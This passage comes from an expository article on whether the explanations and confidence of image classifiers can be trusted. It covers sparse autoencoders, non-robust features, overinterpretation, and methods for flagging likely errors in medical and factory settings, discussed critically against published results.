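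Another of their examples does leave part of the prediction unexplained. Three features point in directions 120 degrees apart and have true values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, which gives a representation of about (0.17, 0.3). The autoencoder recovers values of 0.3, 0 and 0, and rebuilds the representation as (0, 0.3). If the head gives the first number a weight of 10, about 1.7 of the logit is unexplained, even though only three ordinary features produced it. In this case the representation still held the information needed to explain that part, since feature values of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would have rebuilt the representation exactly.

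The recovery works when features are extremely sparse. As the chance that any given feature is present approaches zero, pictures with two features at once become negligible, and nothing cancels a feature that appears alone. A patch of 1.0 without a pacemaker comes back as 1.0. Cui and colleagues prove that in this limit the autoencoder recovers every feature exactly if it has at least as many hidden units as there are features and no feature's direction partly reinforces another's. If the two numbers are equal, this is the only optimal solution, apart from reordering the features.

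Ordinary photographs probably don't meet the condition. A street scene contains wheels, windows and people at once, and wheels tend to appear with roads, whereas the theory treats features as independent. As a partial remedy, Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight in training to the parts of the representation that mix the most features, and they report that this makes the recovered features easier to interpret.

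Simulations suggest that the problem can be severe. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) generated data from known features. Three of the four leading designs they tried recovered only 7–9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

An investigator can test whether a concept is spread across many units by training a simple classifier to read it from all the units at once. If the classifier succeeds where no single unit does, the concept is present but distributed. A readable concept may still have no influence on the score, so the investigator then has to remove the whole direction the classifier uses from the representation and see whether the margin changes. To check whether a unit serves several features, the investigator can look at pictures that activate it weakly or moderately as well as those that activate it most strongly.

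We can infer little from a remainder with this cause about whether the label is right, since it may come from exactly the evidence a radiologist would use. The cancelling pair is the exception. If a pacemaker keeps the prediction head from detecting a cloudy patch, the classifier may miss pneumonia in patients with pacemakers.

### Patterns that people do not see

Standard training adjusts a network to predict labels correctly, using any pattern in the pictures that helps. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, point out that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. They define a feature f as any function that turns a picture x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, so that its sign tends to match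 the label. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after someone alters each picture in whatever small way lowers y·f(x) most. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

An invisible change can reverse a useful feature. Suppose pneumonia X-rays from one scanner carry a pattern, too faint to see, that makes each of 10,000 pixels lighter or darker by 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. A unit that adds up these deviations, with signs that match the pattern so they don't cancel, gets 10,000 × 0.005 = 50, a strong signal. Shifting each pixel by 0.01 against the pattern turns the 50 into −50, and the picture still looks the same.

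To test whether real classifiers learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost nothing else predicted the label. For each photograph, they picked another class at random and changed the pixels imperceptibly until a standard classifier assigned the photograph to that class. They then relabelled the photograph to match, so a dog might be labelled "cat" and the whole training set looked mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

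The new network correctly classified 63.3% of images from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. On a simplified version of ImageNet, the new network reached 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for normal training. In a harsher variant, every dog got the same wrong label, so the visible features were consistently paired with the wrong class. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 43.7%. The network could only have reached this accuracy by learning patterns from the imperceptible changes and finding the same patterns in untouched photographs.

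Later work has disputed what these patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of meaningful features, such as a cat's whiskers. If so, the gap between what the network uses and what people see would be narrower. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful features at all and whether a network could learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates them from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one network's weights rather than patterns in the data. These objections concern how much of the effect non-robust features account for, and they do not overturn the result that networks can learn something from such changes that works on new photographs.

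If a classifier relies on such features, a better explanation method won't remove the unexplained part of its predictions. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations of these classifiers cannot be both faithful and meaningful to people unless the classifiers are trained differently.

### Confident predictions from a few pixels

Carter and colleagues approached the same problem by changing pictures only by masking pixels. They start with a whole picture and the class that the network predicts for it. They try masking each remaining pixel in turn, permanently mask the one whose loss lowers the network's confidence in that class least, and repeat this until every pixel is masked. They then restore pixels, starting with the last one masked, until the confidence reaches a chosen threshold. The restored pixels form a small set that is enough on its own for a confident prediction. This would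 take about 4 billion runs of the network for an ImageNet picture, which has 89,401 pixels, so for ImageNet they used a faster version that estimates the importance of all the pixels together and masks 100 at a time.

On CIFAR-10, the sets of pixels that still gave 99% confidence averaged between 2.2% and 2.5% of the picture for the three networks, or about 25 pixels out of 1,024. On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed 9.1% of the picture on average for 90% confidence. Those pixels often lay outside the object. For "pizza" they traced the plate and the table, for "giant panda" they included bamboo, and for "traffic light" they were in the sky.

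Four people classified 100 of the CIFAR-10 pictures with 95% of the pixels masked. They were right 19.2% of the time, compared with about 94% for people who see whole pictures. With half of the pixels visible, they were right 68.2% of the time. The networks classified pictures with 95% of the pixels masked about as accurately as the originals.

A network might be overconfident on strange inputs without having learned anything real from them. To check for this, Carter and colleagues trained networks from scratch on only the selected pixels and tested them on pictures cut down in the same way. For comparison, they trained others on the same number of randomly chosen pixels.

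| Pictures used for training and testing | CIFAR-10 (ResNet18) | ImageNet (Inception v3) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pictures | 95.2% | 77.2% |
| Selected pixels (5% or 10%) | 95.0% | 71.4% |
| Random pixels (5% or 10%) | 51.3% | 64.5% |

Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels carry real statistical signals. They use the term "overinterpretation" for a classifier finding strong evidence in such meaningless-looking regions. However, the random-pixel results weaken the ImageNet finding. A tenth of an ImageNet picture is almost 9,000 pixels, which form a coarse copy of the whole scene even when scattered at random, and a network can reach most of its full-image accuracy from that copy.

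The CIFAR-10 result has a different weakness. A network that had seen the whole picture chose which pixels to keep, and that choice may itself reveal the class. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that a selector trained to explain predictions can encode the class by keeping at most one feature of each input. It could keep the top-left pixel for a cat and the top-right pixel for a dog, and a second network could then read the class from the pixel's position and ignore its colour. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) proposes the criterion that knowing which features a method selected should not change the probability of any label. Carter and colleagues did not train their procedure to encode the class this way, but its design does not guarantee that it meets this criterion. Some of the rise from 51% to 95% could therefore come from the positions of the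 pixels.

The finding about the original networks is safer. They were trained on whole pictures, yet they gave at least 99% confidence to fragments that people could rarely recognise. But a fragment that is sufficient on its own may not be what the network used when given the whole picture.

Carter and colleagues still found overinterpretation in a network trained to withstand imperceptible changes to images, so overinterpretation and non-robust features overlap but are not the same thing.

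### Valid on the benchmark, fragile elsewhere

In the MIT EECS article *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*, Carter calls overinterpretation "a dataset problem". A benchmark's training and test pictures usually come from the same source. If skies appear with traffic lights in the training pictures, they also do in the test pictures, so a classifier that uses the sky scores well for a legitimate statistical reason. The test cannot reveal this reliance on the sky because the same pattern holds in the test pictures, though it may not hold in pictures from another source.

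Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues on five collections of medical pictures. On chest X-rays, a network trained only on the imperceptible patterns reached 81.6% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class), where guessing gives 50%. They then compared ordinary networks with networks that were trained to resist imperceptible changes and so have to rely mainly on robust features. The test pictures included some corrupted by noise, blur, changed contrast and similar damage.

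| Collection | Features used | Original test pictures | Corrupted test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | all | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue slides | mainly robust | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | all | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retinal scans | mainly robust | 72.6% | 60.9% |

A hospital that tested both retinal classifiers on its own clean scans would choose the first and gain ten points. If its next scanner produced noisier pictures, it could lose more than thirty. The chest X-rays were an exception, because the robust network was not the best on corrupted pictures and even the network trained only on imperceptible patterns did well. Imperceptible patterns are therefore not necessarily fragile, and someone has to test them against the changes that are likely in use. Mouton and colleagues used artificially corrupted pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels, so the effects may differ in size when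 a classifier moves to another hospital.

One can test whether a single prediction rests on such patterns by altering the image in ways a person would barely notice, such as a light blur or a crop of a few pixels, and checking whether the label or the unexplained remainder changes. A stable result does not prove that the reasons are sound, because a classifier that relies on a hospital tag would also give a stable result under a light blur.

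### Do newer models still behave this way?

Most of the networks in those experiments are old designs. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) looked for minimal sets of pixels that were enough for 15 ImageNet models, some with over a billion parameters, to give their original label. Their tool masks parts of a picture in many combinations, ranks the pixels by how much they matter to the label, and restores them in that order until the original label returns. The older Inception models needed about a quarter of the picture, while EVA Giant, one of the largest models, needed 5.4%.

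These figures are not directly comparable with those of Carter and colleagues, because Kelly and colleagues required only the same label, at any confidence. Small sets of pixels are also not necessarily a problem, since a better model may recognise an object from less of it. Kelly and colleagues cite earlier tests in which such sets almost always lay on or overlapped the object, which is less worrying than if they had lain in the sky. But in one of their examples, the best models labelled a grey fox "hyena", and the pixels that sufficed for that label did not include the black-striped tail that a person would use to identify the fox.

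The number of pixels is not a reliable warning sign by itself, because Carter and colleagues found smaller sets for wrong labels than for right ones, while Kelly and colleagues found slightly larger ones.

*Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard ResNet-50 with a robustly trained one on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. Only the standard network was right on 5,002 of them, as one would expect if it benefits from patterns that the robust network ignores. But on another 2,140 pictures, only the robust network was right. When Zhang and colleagues filtered the fine detail out of these 2,140 pictures, the standard network got 31.8% of them right. They infer that fine detail had been misleading the standard network.

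That figure calls for caution because Zhang and colleagues chose the 2,140 pictures from those the standard network got wrong, so accuracy started at zero and any change to the pictures could only raise it. Their transplant experiment is stronger evidence. They put the fine detail from a misclassified picture into a picture that both networks classified correctly, and the wrong label carried over in only 0.17% of cases. The detail misled the network almost only in combination with the picture it came from. A method that gives each concept one fixed direction and one fixed meaning would have trouble describing this pattern, so the pattern would tend to end up in the unexplained remainder.

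Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the 2,140 pictures from the group, but others entered it and the total hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues found similar groups when they compared standard and robust versions of several other networks, including vision transformers.

Improvements in models have not made their perception more like people's, either. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) found that larger models and longer training, which usually raise accuracy, lowered agreement with human perception. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) found that models with similar benchmark scores can differ widely in whether they group shapes as people do. These findings do not establish how easily people can understand the models' features. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) suggests that features are easier to understand when the model sorts pictures into the same broad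 categories as people do, and that agreement on fine visual detail matters less.

### A picture unlike the training data

A network and a concept extractor both compute scores for any grid of numbers, including kinds of picture that were not in the training data. The unexplained remainder can be much larger for those pictures. In the earlier example, the class has the weight vector (3, 4) and the only known concept accounts for the first number. If the second number never exceeded 0.1 in the original hospital's pictures, the remainder never exceeded 0.4, and the explanations looked nearly complete. If a new scanner raises the second number to 1.5, the remainder rises to 6.0, even though the classifier and the concepts have not changed.

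A network can do badly on unfamiliar pictures, even ones that are easy for people. Carter and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on images reduced to 5% of their pixels. The networks classified 95% of such fragments correctly, but only 21% of whole photographs. A whole photograph contains everything in the fragment and is far easier for a person to classify, but these networks had not been trained on any.

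An investigator can compare the remainder for a new picture with the remainders for held-out pictures from the original source. If hardly any of those came close to 2.1, the new picture is unusual in some way the concepts do not cover. Refitting the concepts on pictures from the new hospital may then reduce the remainder. That would improve the explanation, but showing that the classifier is accurate at the new hospital requires correctly labelled pictures from there.

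This cause most directly weakens the case for trusting the classifier because of its test record, since the new X-ray no longer resembles the tested ones. The label may still be right, for instance if the new scanner changed only the background and the classifier's head gives the background little weight.

### A failure of the explanation method

Sometimes the unexplained part of a prediction comes from the method rather than the classifier, as with the margin of 2 × cloudiness × blur.

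Carter and colleagues found a failure of this kind in their own work. For one CIFAR-10 network, the selected pixels clustered along the bottom edge of the pictures, which suggested that the network relied on that area. The cause was probably the procedure's tie-breaking rule, which always chose in the same order among pixels that mattered equally little. When they broke ties at random instead, the selected pixels moved towards the centre.

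This also affects how to read the ImageNet result, where the selected pixels clustered at the borders. Carter and colleagues used their faster procedure on ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 that procedure also favoured the edges, while the original procedure did not. As they point out, every set is sufficient for the prediction whichever procedure finds it. But a sufficient set at the border does not show that most of the network's evidence is there.

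An explanation computed for the predicted class can also make that class look more likely than it is by leaving out the features that count against it, as *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves. Consistent with this, Carter and colleagues also observed that their networks were on average slightly more confident on the 5% fragments than on the whole pictures.

The best test for a method is a case with a known answer, such as the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues. When the answer is unknown, it helps to compare the method with a random baseline. Korznikov and colleagues made baseline autoencoders by fixing either the features' directions or their activation patterns at random values, and scored them on real activations with the usual measures. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, and 0.73 against 0.72 in a test of editing the model's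 behaviour. If a method barely beats its random version, we can learn little about the classifier from either the part of a prediction that the method explains or the part that it leaves unexplained.

### One remainder, different risks

Suppose an investigator examines patient C's remainder of 2.1. She finds that the classifier spreads "cloudy patch" over many units, and the remainder falls to 0.2 when she measures the whole direction. The prediction then rests on the evidence a radiologist would use, and the large remainder was harmless. If instead the margin collapses when she paints out the hospital tag, the prediction depends on the tag, and the remainder was a warning of the kind of result seen with patient D.

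She may also find that the 2.1 comes from a faint texture that no radiologist can see and that accompanied pneumonia in all the hospital's past X-rays. Whether that is dangerous depends on what causes the texture, which the image alone doesn't show. If the infected lung causes it, the texture should accompany the disease elsewhere too. If it comes from the portable scanner that the hospital uses for its sickest patients, the classifier will stay accurate there only until the hospital replaces the scanner.

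## Are poorly supported predictions wrong more often?

A doctor cannot investigate the cause of the unexplained remainder for each patient, but its size could still warn her if it predicts errors. Researchers have tested several signals of this kind, which measure how well something inside the model, such as similar training pictures or recognisable concepts, supports the label. To be useful, such a signal has to reveal errors that the classifier's own confidence does not.

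### Confidence is the score to beat

A failure-prediction method scores each label, and the user accepts labels that score above a threshold and sends the rest to a person. The standard baseline score is the classifier's own confidence, the maximum softmax probability. It requires no extra computation and works fairly well because confidence tends to be lower when the label is wrong. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (Nguyen, Li and Peng, 2025) cites a 2023 comparison by Jaeger and colleagues in which this baseline remained the best score across a wide range of datasets and networks.

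Two metrics measure how well a score separates correct predictions from wrong ones. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random scores give 50%. Suppose a classifier is correct on three pictures with confidences of 99%, 95% and 80%, and wrong on two with confidences of 90% and 60%. The correct prediction scores higher in five of the six correct-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. FPR95 is the share of wrong predictions that a user would accept with a threshold that accepts 95% of the correct ones. Lower is better, and values above 50% are common.

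A known weakness of confidence is that it can be just as high for a picture unlike any in the training data. Suppose a classifier with two classes computes its margin as 3 times the first number in the representation plus 4 times the second. The representations (0.5, 0.25) and (0.1, 0.55) both give a margin of 2.5 and a confidence of 92%. If the second number never exceeded 0.3 in the training X-rays, the second picture is unlike all of them, but its confidence is the same. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) makes the general point that, around any given picture, confidence responds to small changes in the representation along only one direction. For a vision transformer whose representation has 768 numbers, there are 767 other independent directions in which a small change has almost no effect on confidence.

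The representation therefore contains information that the confidence figure leaves out. Whether that information helps to predict errors is an empirical matter.

### Counting the neighbours that disagree

One way to measure support is to check whether the classifier processes a new picture much as it processed training pictures with the same label. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) measured this by storing every layer's activations for all the training pictures. For a new picture, they found the 75 training pictures with the most similar activations at each layer and counted how many of these neighbours had a label other than the one being considered.

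The count means little until one knows what is normal. Papernot and McDaniel therefore computed the same count for a calibration set, a few hundred pictures with known labels that they had kept out of training. The credibility of a label is the share of calibration pictures whose own count is at least as high:

credibility = (calibration pictures with at least as many dissenting neighbours) / (all calibration pictures)

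The method computes this share for every label and predicts the label with the highest share. Its accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the original network's on all three datasets.

Suppose an X-ray has 300 neighbours across a network's four layers, and 12 of them have a label other than "pneumonia". In a calibration set of 200 X-rays, 4 have at least 12 neighbours whose labels differ from their own, so the credibility of "pneumonia" is 4/200, or 0.02. Although 96% of the X-ray's neighbours are labelled "pneumonia", that agreement is unusually weak for this network, because the other 196 calibration X-rays have fewer than 12 such neighbours.

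A credibility of 0.02 for "pneumonia" means that the X-ray is unusual, not that the label has a 2% chance of being right. "Pneumonia" may still be the better of the two labels, because "no pneumonia" has 288 dissenting neighbours and might have a credibility of only 0.005. To find out how often such labels are wrong, a hospital would have to collect many X-rays with low credibility and check the diagnoses.

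Papernot and McDaniel tested credibility on pictures unlike the training data. In their summary, they report credibility below 10%, compared with 20–50% for the network's own confidence. Their detailed figures match that summary for a network trained on handwritten digits, but not for one trained on photographs of house numbers.

| Training pictures | Unfamiliar pictures | Average credibility | Average softmax confidence |
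|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Letters | 6% | 33% |
| Handwritten digits | Rotated digits | 9% | 31% |
| House numbers | Animals and objects | 15% | 52% |
| House numbers | Rotated house numbers | 18% | 33% |

These averages show that credibility falls on unfamiliar pictures, but not that it predicts errors better than confidence does. The network's confidence on ordinary test pictures was almost always above 80%, so an average confidence of 33% is also a clear warning. A fair comparison would need to measure how much the scores of right and wrong predictions overlap, which averages do not show. A prediction on an unfamiliar picture is also not necessarily wrong. A digit classifier cannot be right about a letter, but it may be right about a rotated digit.

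Papernot and McDaniel looked for ordinary test pictures to which their method gave a highly credible label that differed from the official one. Several of the pictures they show had a wrong official label, such as a 4 recorded as a 9, and others were ambiguous. In these cases, strong support from neighbours was a better guide than the official label.

Low credibility is a less useful guide. In a later paper, *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) report that their version of the method classified 98.83% of handwritten digits correctly. When they rejected every prediction with a credibility below 0.1, the share of predictions that were both accepted and correct fell to 91.15%, so the threshold rejected correct labels on 7.68% of all the pictures. Only 1.17% of the labels were wrong to begin with, so even if the threshold caught every error, at least 86%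 of the rejected labels were right. Low credibility may still have made an error several times more likely, but errors were too rare for most of the rejected labels to be wrong.

Sitawarin and Wagner, who focused mainly on attacks, found that credibility does not reliably detect images deliberately altered to fool the system, although they considered it a more robust detector than softmax confidence.

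The neighbours can also help explain a decision. Papernot and McDaniel examined a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a standard network labelled "basketball". Earlier researchers had used it as an example of racial bias. The closest training pictures with that label showed players, seven of them black and three white, with a ball in the air. This suggested testing the ball's effect, so Papernot and McDaniel cropped it out. The label changed to "racket", and the neighbours became white tennis players on grass. They infer from the change that the ball contributed to the first label, possibly along with skin colour. Even when neighbours agree, the network may have chosen the label for a bad reason, since X-rays can be neighbours because they share a hospital tag.

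### What distance adds to confidence

Recent work has directly compared neighbour and distance measures with confidence. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 and measured how far each test picture's representation lay from the average for its predicted class, calculated from pictures the network had classified correctly.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 92.3% |
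| Distance from the class average | 82.2% |
| Confidence, entropy and distance combined | 88.1% |

Entropy here measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes. Entropy alone did as well as the maximum softmax probability.

The distance score of 82.2% is well above guessing, so predictions that lie far from the typical representation of their class are wrong more often. But confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones better, and adding distance to it made the result worse. Gogulapati also chose thresholds that kept the error rate among accepted labels below 5% with a statistical guarantee. With entropy alone, the system could accept 84.8% of the test pictures. With all three signals, it accepted 80.6%, and its observed error rate was slightly higher. On 10,000 pictures, using all three signals would send about 420 more to a person for no benefit.

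This result comes from one network, trained once and tested only on pictures like its training data. The distance measure was deliberately simple, and Gogulapati fitted the combination to 1,000 pictures that included only 76 errors. A better measure or more errors to learn from might change the result.

Shin and Kim offer an explanation for why distance often adds so little to confidence. Training pushes the representations of different classes apart along the directions that the classifier's head uses. A picture between two classes is therefore far from the typical member of either and also gets low confidence, so both measures detect the same problem. In their tests, measuring unusualness within the predicted class instead of across all classes improved the AUROC by 5.6 points when they used distance alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined distance with confidence.

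They therefore looked at what remains of the representation after removing its main patterns. Their method, CANARY, works as follows:

1. It finds the 512 directions along which the representations of correctly classified training pictures vary most, and removes them. For a representation of 768 numbers, this leaves a residual with 256 dimensions.
2. It measures the distance from the new picture's residual to its 100th-nearest neighbour among correctly classified training pictures of the predicted class.
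3. It converts the distance into the share of correctly classified validation pictures that lie even further away. A share of 0.02 means that only 2% are more unusual.
4. It converts the confidence into a similar share and combines the two, with a weight chosen on ordinary validation pictures.

The combined score is a weighted product of the confidence share and the residual share. Suppose confidence gets a weight of 0.8 and the residual gets 0.2. A picture with a confidence share of 0.40 and an ordinary residual share of 0.50 scores 0.40^0.8 × 0.50^0.2, or about 0.42. A second picture with the same confidence share but a residual share of 0.02 scores about 0.22, so the user would check its label first.

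Shin and Kim tested this on 385 combinations of a network and a set of altered or unusual pictures. The combined score matched or beat confidence in 382 of them by their main measure of ranking quality, and in 379 by AUROC, where the worst loss was 0.02 percentage points. Adding the residual helped more when confidence was a weaker guide to begin with. In a comparison of two versions of the same network, it raised AUROC by 0.42 points for the version with the weaker confidence measure and by 0.08 points for the other. The largest gains came on naturally unusual photographs, such as those selected because they fool classifiers, and on drawings and other renditions of familiar objects.

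*DANCE* (2026) also uses neighbours for a related task, choosing a set of possible labels for each picture instead of a single label. Deep k-nearest neighbours is one of the methods it tries to improve on.

The results of Gogulapati and of Shin and Kim are compatible. On familiar pictures, a good classifier's confidence already reflects most of what distance can reveal about errors. On unfamiliar pictures, distance can add more information, which comes from parts of the representation that tend to have little influence on the usual distance measures.

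### Whether the strongest concepts belong to the predicted class

A doctor cannot tell from distances what is missing. Nguyen and colleagues tried to predict errors from readable concepts instead, with a method called ORCA. It uses CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, which can score how well any phrase matches any picture. Each class has a list of K phrases, such as "humps on back" and "shaggy coat" for "camel". ORCA scores the picture against the phrases for all the classes and keeps the K highest-scoring phrases overall.

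If the model recognises a camel, most of those top phrases should come from the camel's list. If they come from several lists, the model may not be distinguishing the classes clearly. The simpler version of the method, ORCA-B, predicts the class with the most phrases in the top K and uses that class's share of the K phrases as its score. ORCA-R gives more weight to higher-ranked phrases.

With K = 4, ORCA-R gives the four ranks weights of about 0.34, 0.29, 0.23 and 0.14. If three of the top four phrases describe a camel and one describes a horse, ORCA-B gives "camel" a score of 0.75 wherever the horse phrase ranks. ORCA-R gives it 0.77 if the horse phrase comes third, but 0.66 if it comes first.

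Nguyen and colleagues compared both versions with nine baselines, each pairing one of three ways of using CLIP as a classifier with one of three confidence scores. The table gives results for one of their two networks, ViT-B/32. The "best baseline" is chosen separately for each row, so the method can vary.

| Pictures | Measure | Best baseline | ORCA-B | ORCA-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC (higher is better) | 89.28 | 87.34 | 89.00 |
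| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 (lower is better) | 57.03 | 50.52 | 52.70 |
| ImageNet | AUROC | 80.77 | 80.77 | 80.91 |
| ImageNet | FPR95 | 71.34 | 69.19 | 71.70 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | AUROC | 76.67 | 76.20 | 77.55 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | FPR95 | 77.54 | 77.80 | 71.29 |

On ImageNet, ORCA-R's AUROC is only 0.14 points above the best baseline's, and its FPR95 is slightly worse. ORCA-B ties with the baseline on AUROC but lowers FPR95 by 2.15 points. On CIFAR-10, neither version beats the best baseline on AUROC, although both lower FPR95 considerably.

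The practical effect on ImageNet is small. The classifiers were right on about 63% of the pictures, so about 370 of every 1,000 labels would be wrong. With a threshold that accepts 95% of the right labels, the best baseline would also accept about 264 of those wrong labels, and ORCA-B would accept about 256. In either case, roughly 30% of the accepted labels would be wrong.

The best ImageNet baseline already used concepts. It averaged the scores of each class's phrases, converted the averages to probabilities and took the highest. A version of CLIP that used only class names had an AUROC of 79.44 and an FPR95 of 72.91. Reading concepts therefore seems to help a little, but most of the AUROC gain comes from averaging them, and the ranking adds almost nothing to it.

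ORCA is most informative when the evidence is mixed. In one example, a picture of a ship near a road gets a high standard confidence score for "automobile". The top phrases include "road vehicle" and "four wheels", which belong to the automobile, but also "cargo area" and "trailer", which belong to the truck. ORCA's score falls, and a person can see that the road probably caused the error. If all the top phrases had belonged to the automobile, ORCA's score would have been high even though the label was still wrong. This happens with Patient B's X-ray, where the concepts agree on the wrong diagnosis.

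ORCA also does not measure how well concepts account for another classifier's decision. It uses its ranking of phrases to produce both the label and the score, so a hospital that used ORCA would be replacing its classifier. The phrases come from a language model or an existing collection, and evidence they don't cover affects neither the label nor the score.

### Training a second network to recognise failure

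A sparse autoencoder can find features without a list of concepts written in advance, and one can then learn which of those features go with errors. *FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) does this for CLIP with an autoencoder that has 49,152 features. For each picture, the 300 most active features go into a small network, which predicts whether CLIP's label is right and, if it is wrong, the type of failure.

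Training has three stages. The autoencoder first learns to rebuild CLIP's activations. The small network then learns to predict failures from the autoencoder's features, which stay fixed. In the last stage, Ma and colleagues train both together, so that the features become more useful for predicting failures.

The full method reached an AUROC of 93.9% on CIFAR-10, 85.6% on CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and 81.4% on ImageNet. Ma and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones accounted for this performance.

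| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations, no autoencoder | 77.6 | 68.2 | 64.6 |
| Autoencoder, without the last stage | 82.1 | 73.4 | 70.2 |
| Autoencoder, without the middle stage | 90.8 | 80.2 | 77.4 |
| Full method | 93.9 | 85.6 | 81.4 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the sparse features are essential. The features as originally learned add 4.5 to 5.6 points over raw activations, and the last stage, which trains them on examples of failure, adds another 11 to 12. But the comparison does not include an ordinary layer of the same size trained on the same examples, which might have achieved much of the gain without sparse features.

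Ma and colleagues compared their method with both versions of ORCA and with two networks trained to predict failure, the better of which reached 91.7%, 80.6% and 77.6%. They did not include the maximum softmax probability as a baseline, so these results do not establish that the sparse features contain any information beyond CLIP's own confidence.

Confidence figures from other work can't fill the gap either, because the test pictures differ. ORCA-R had an AUROC of 80.91% on ImageNet in its developers' tests, which used ordinary pictures. It had 60.5% in the tests of Ma and colleagues, which used a related version of CLIP and included damaged and deliberately altered pictures. An 81.4% on the second test therefore can't be compared directly with an 80.8% for confidence on the first.

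Ma and colleagues collected two groups of failures for training: ordinary pictures that CLIP misclassified, and pictures that it misclassified after they added noise, blur, spatter or stronger colours, or used one of two kinds of deliberate attack. They made the test failures in a similar way from different pictures, so the results show that the method recognises new examples of familiar kinds of failure. A hospital may face a kind of failure that nobody simulated, such as one caused by a new scanner. The method may also have learned in part to recognise damage. A blurred picture is more likely to be misclassified, so a blur detector would predict some failures without measuring support for the label. It could not fully separate failures from correct classifications, because the correct examples also included damaged pictures.

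Even so, the features provide some direct evidence that wrong labels have weaker support. Ma and colleagues counted class-specific features, meaning those whose most strongly activating pictures come from few classes. They found 703 among the 1,000 features most often active on correctly classified pictures, and 586 among the 1,000 most often active on ordinary, undamaged pictures that CLIP classified wrongly. In the second list, features that respond to many classes or to a picture's style replaced the missing class-specific ones.

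This difference is between large groups of pictures, and part of it could arise because some classes are harder to recognise and also have fewer specific features. People examined the 2,458 features with the strongest average activation and found a consistent concept tied to a class in only 25.5% of them. The small network can use the remaining features to predict an error, but a doctor cannot use them to explain it.

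### Comparing two heat maps

A factory inspector mostly wants to know whether the classifier has passed a defective part as good, which is a narrower problem than predicting failures in general. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?*, look for these missed defects by comparing heat maps that show which regions of a picture influence the network's decision.

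Dong and colleagues use two existing methods, Grad-CAM and FullGrad. Grad-CAM produces a separate map for each class, based on the last layer. FullGrad combines information from all the layers, and in their examples its maps for the two classes are nearly identical. They interpret the FullGrad map as showing everything that stands out from the background. That map should resemble the Grad-CAM map for "defect" if the part has a defect that the classifier missed, but not if the part is good.

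Dong and colleagues measure the resemblance between two maps by reducing each to a highlighted region and dividing the area the regions share by the total area they cover. Suppose the FullGrad region covers 100 pixels and the "defect" region covers 80, of which 60 are shared. Together they cover 120 pixels, so their overlap is 60/120, or 0.50. If the "background" region covers 300 pixels and shares 40 with the FullGrad region, its overlap is 40/360, or 0.11. Dong and colleagues flag any part for which the two overlaps differ by more than 0.2. Here the difference is 0.39, so an inspector would look at the part again.

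They also tried an enhanced version that alters each picture slightly before computing the maps. The change raises the classifier's "defect" score, which makes faint defects easier to detect. The table shows results for two networks on pictures of commutators, a component of electric motors. It includes only parts that the classifier had passed as good.

| Network and check | Missed defects caught | Good parts flagged |
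|---|---|---|
| Standard, confidence below 95% | 2 of 19 | 13 of 887 |
| Standard, heat maps | 10 of 19 | 64 of 887 |
| Standard, enhanced heat maps | 17 of 19 | 468 of 887 |
| With attention, heat maps | 10 of 14 | 118 of 881 |
| With attention, enhanced heat maps | 14 of 14 | 631 of 881 |

In this factory, a "good" label was about twelve times as likely to be wrong when the heat maps flagged the part (second row). Of the 74 flagged parts, 10 were defective (13.5%), compared with 9 of the 832 unflagged parts (1.1%).

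The claim of 100% recall, meaning that no defective part got through, comes from the last row. To achieve this, the method flagged 72% of the good parts that the classifier had passed. Picking 72% of the passed parts at random would have caught 10 of the 14 defects on average, and all 14 only about 1% of the time, so the maps are better than chance even here. But compared with the ordinary heat maps on the same network, the enhanced version caught 4 more defects and flagged 513 more good parts. A factory that makes brakes might accept the extra false alarms, though inspecting every part by hand would not be much more work.

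The comparison with confidence is too limited to show which signal is better. Dong and colleagues tried only one confidence threshold, which flagged far fewer good parts than the heat maps did. A fair test would raise the threshold until it also flagged 64 good parts, then count the defects it caught. The numbers are also small. On a second set of pictures, the classifier missed only one defect. The heat maps caught it but also flagged 21 good parts.

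### Testing the unexplained remainder itself

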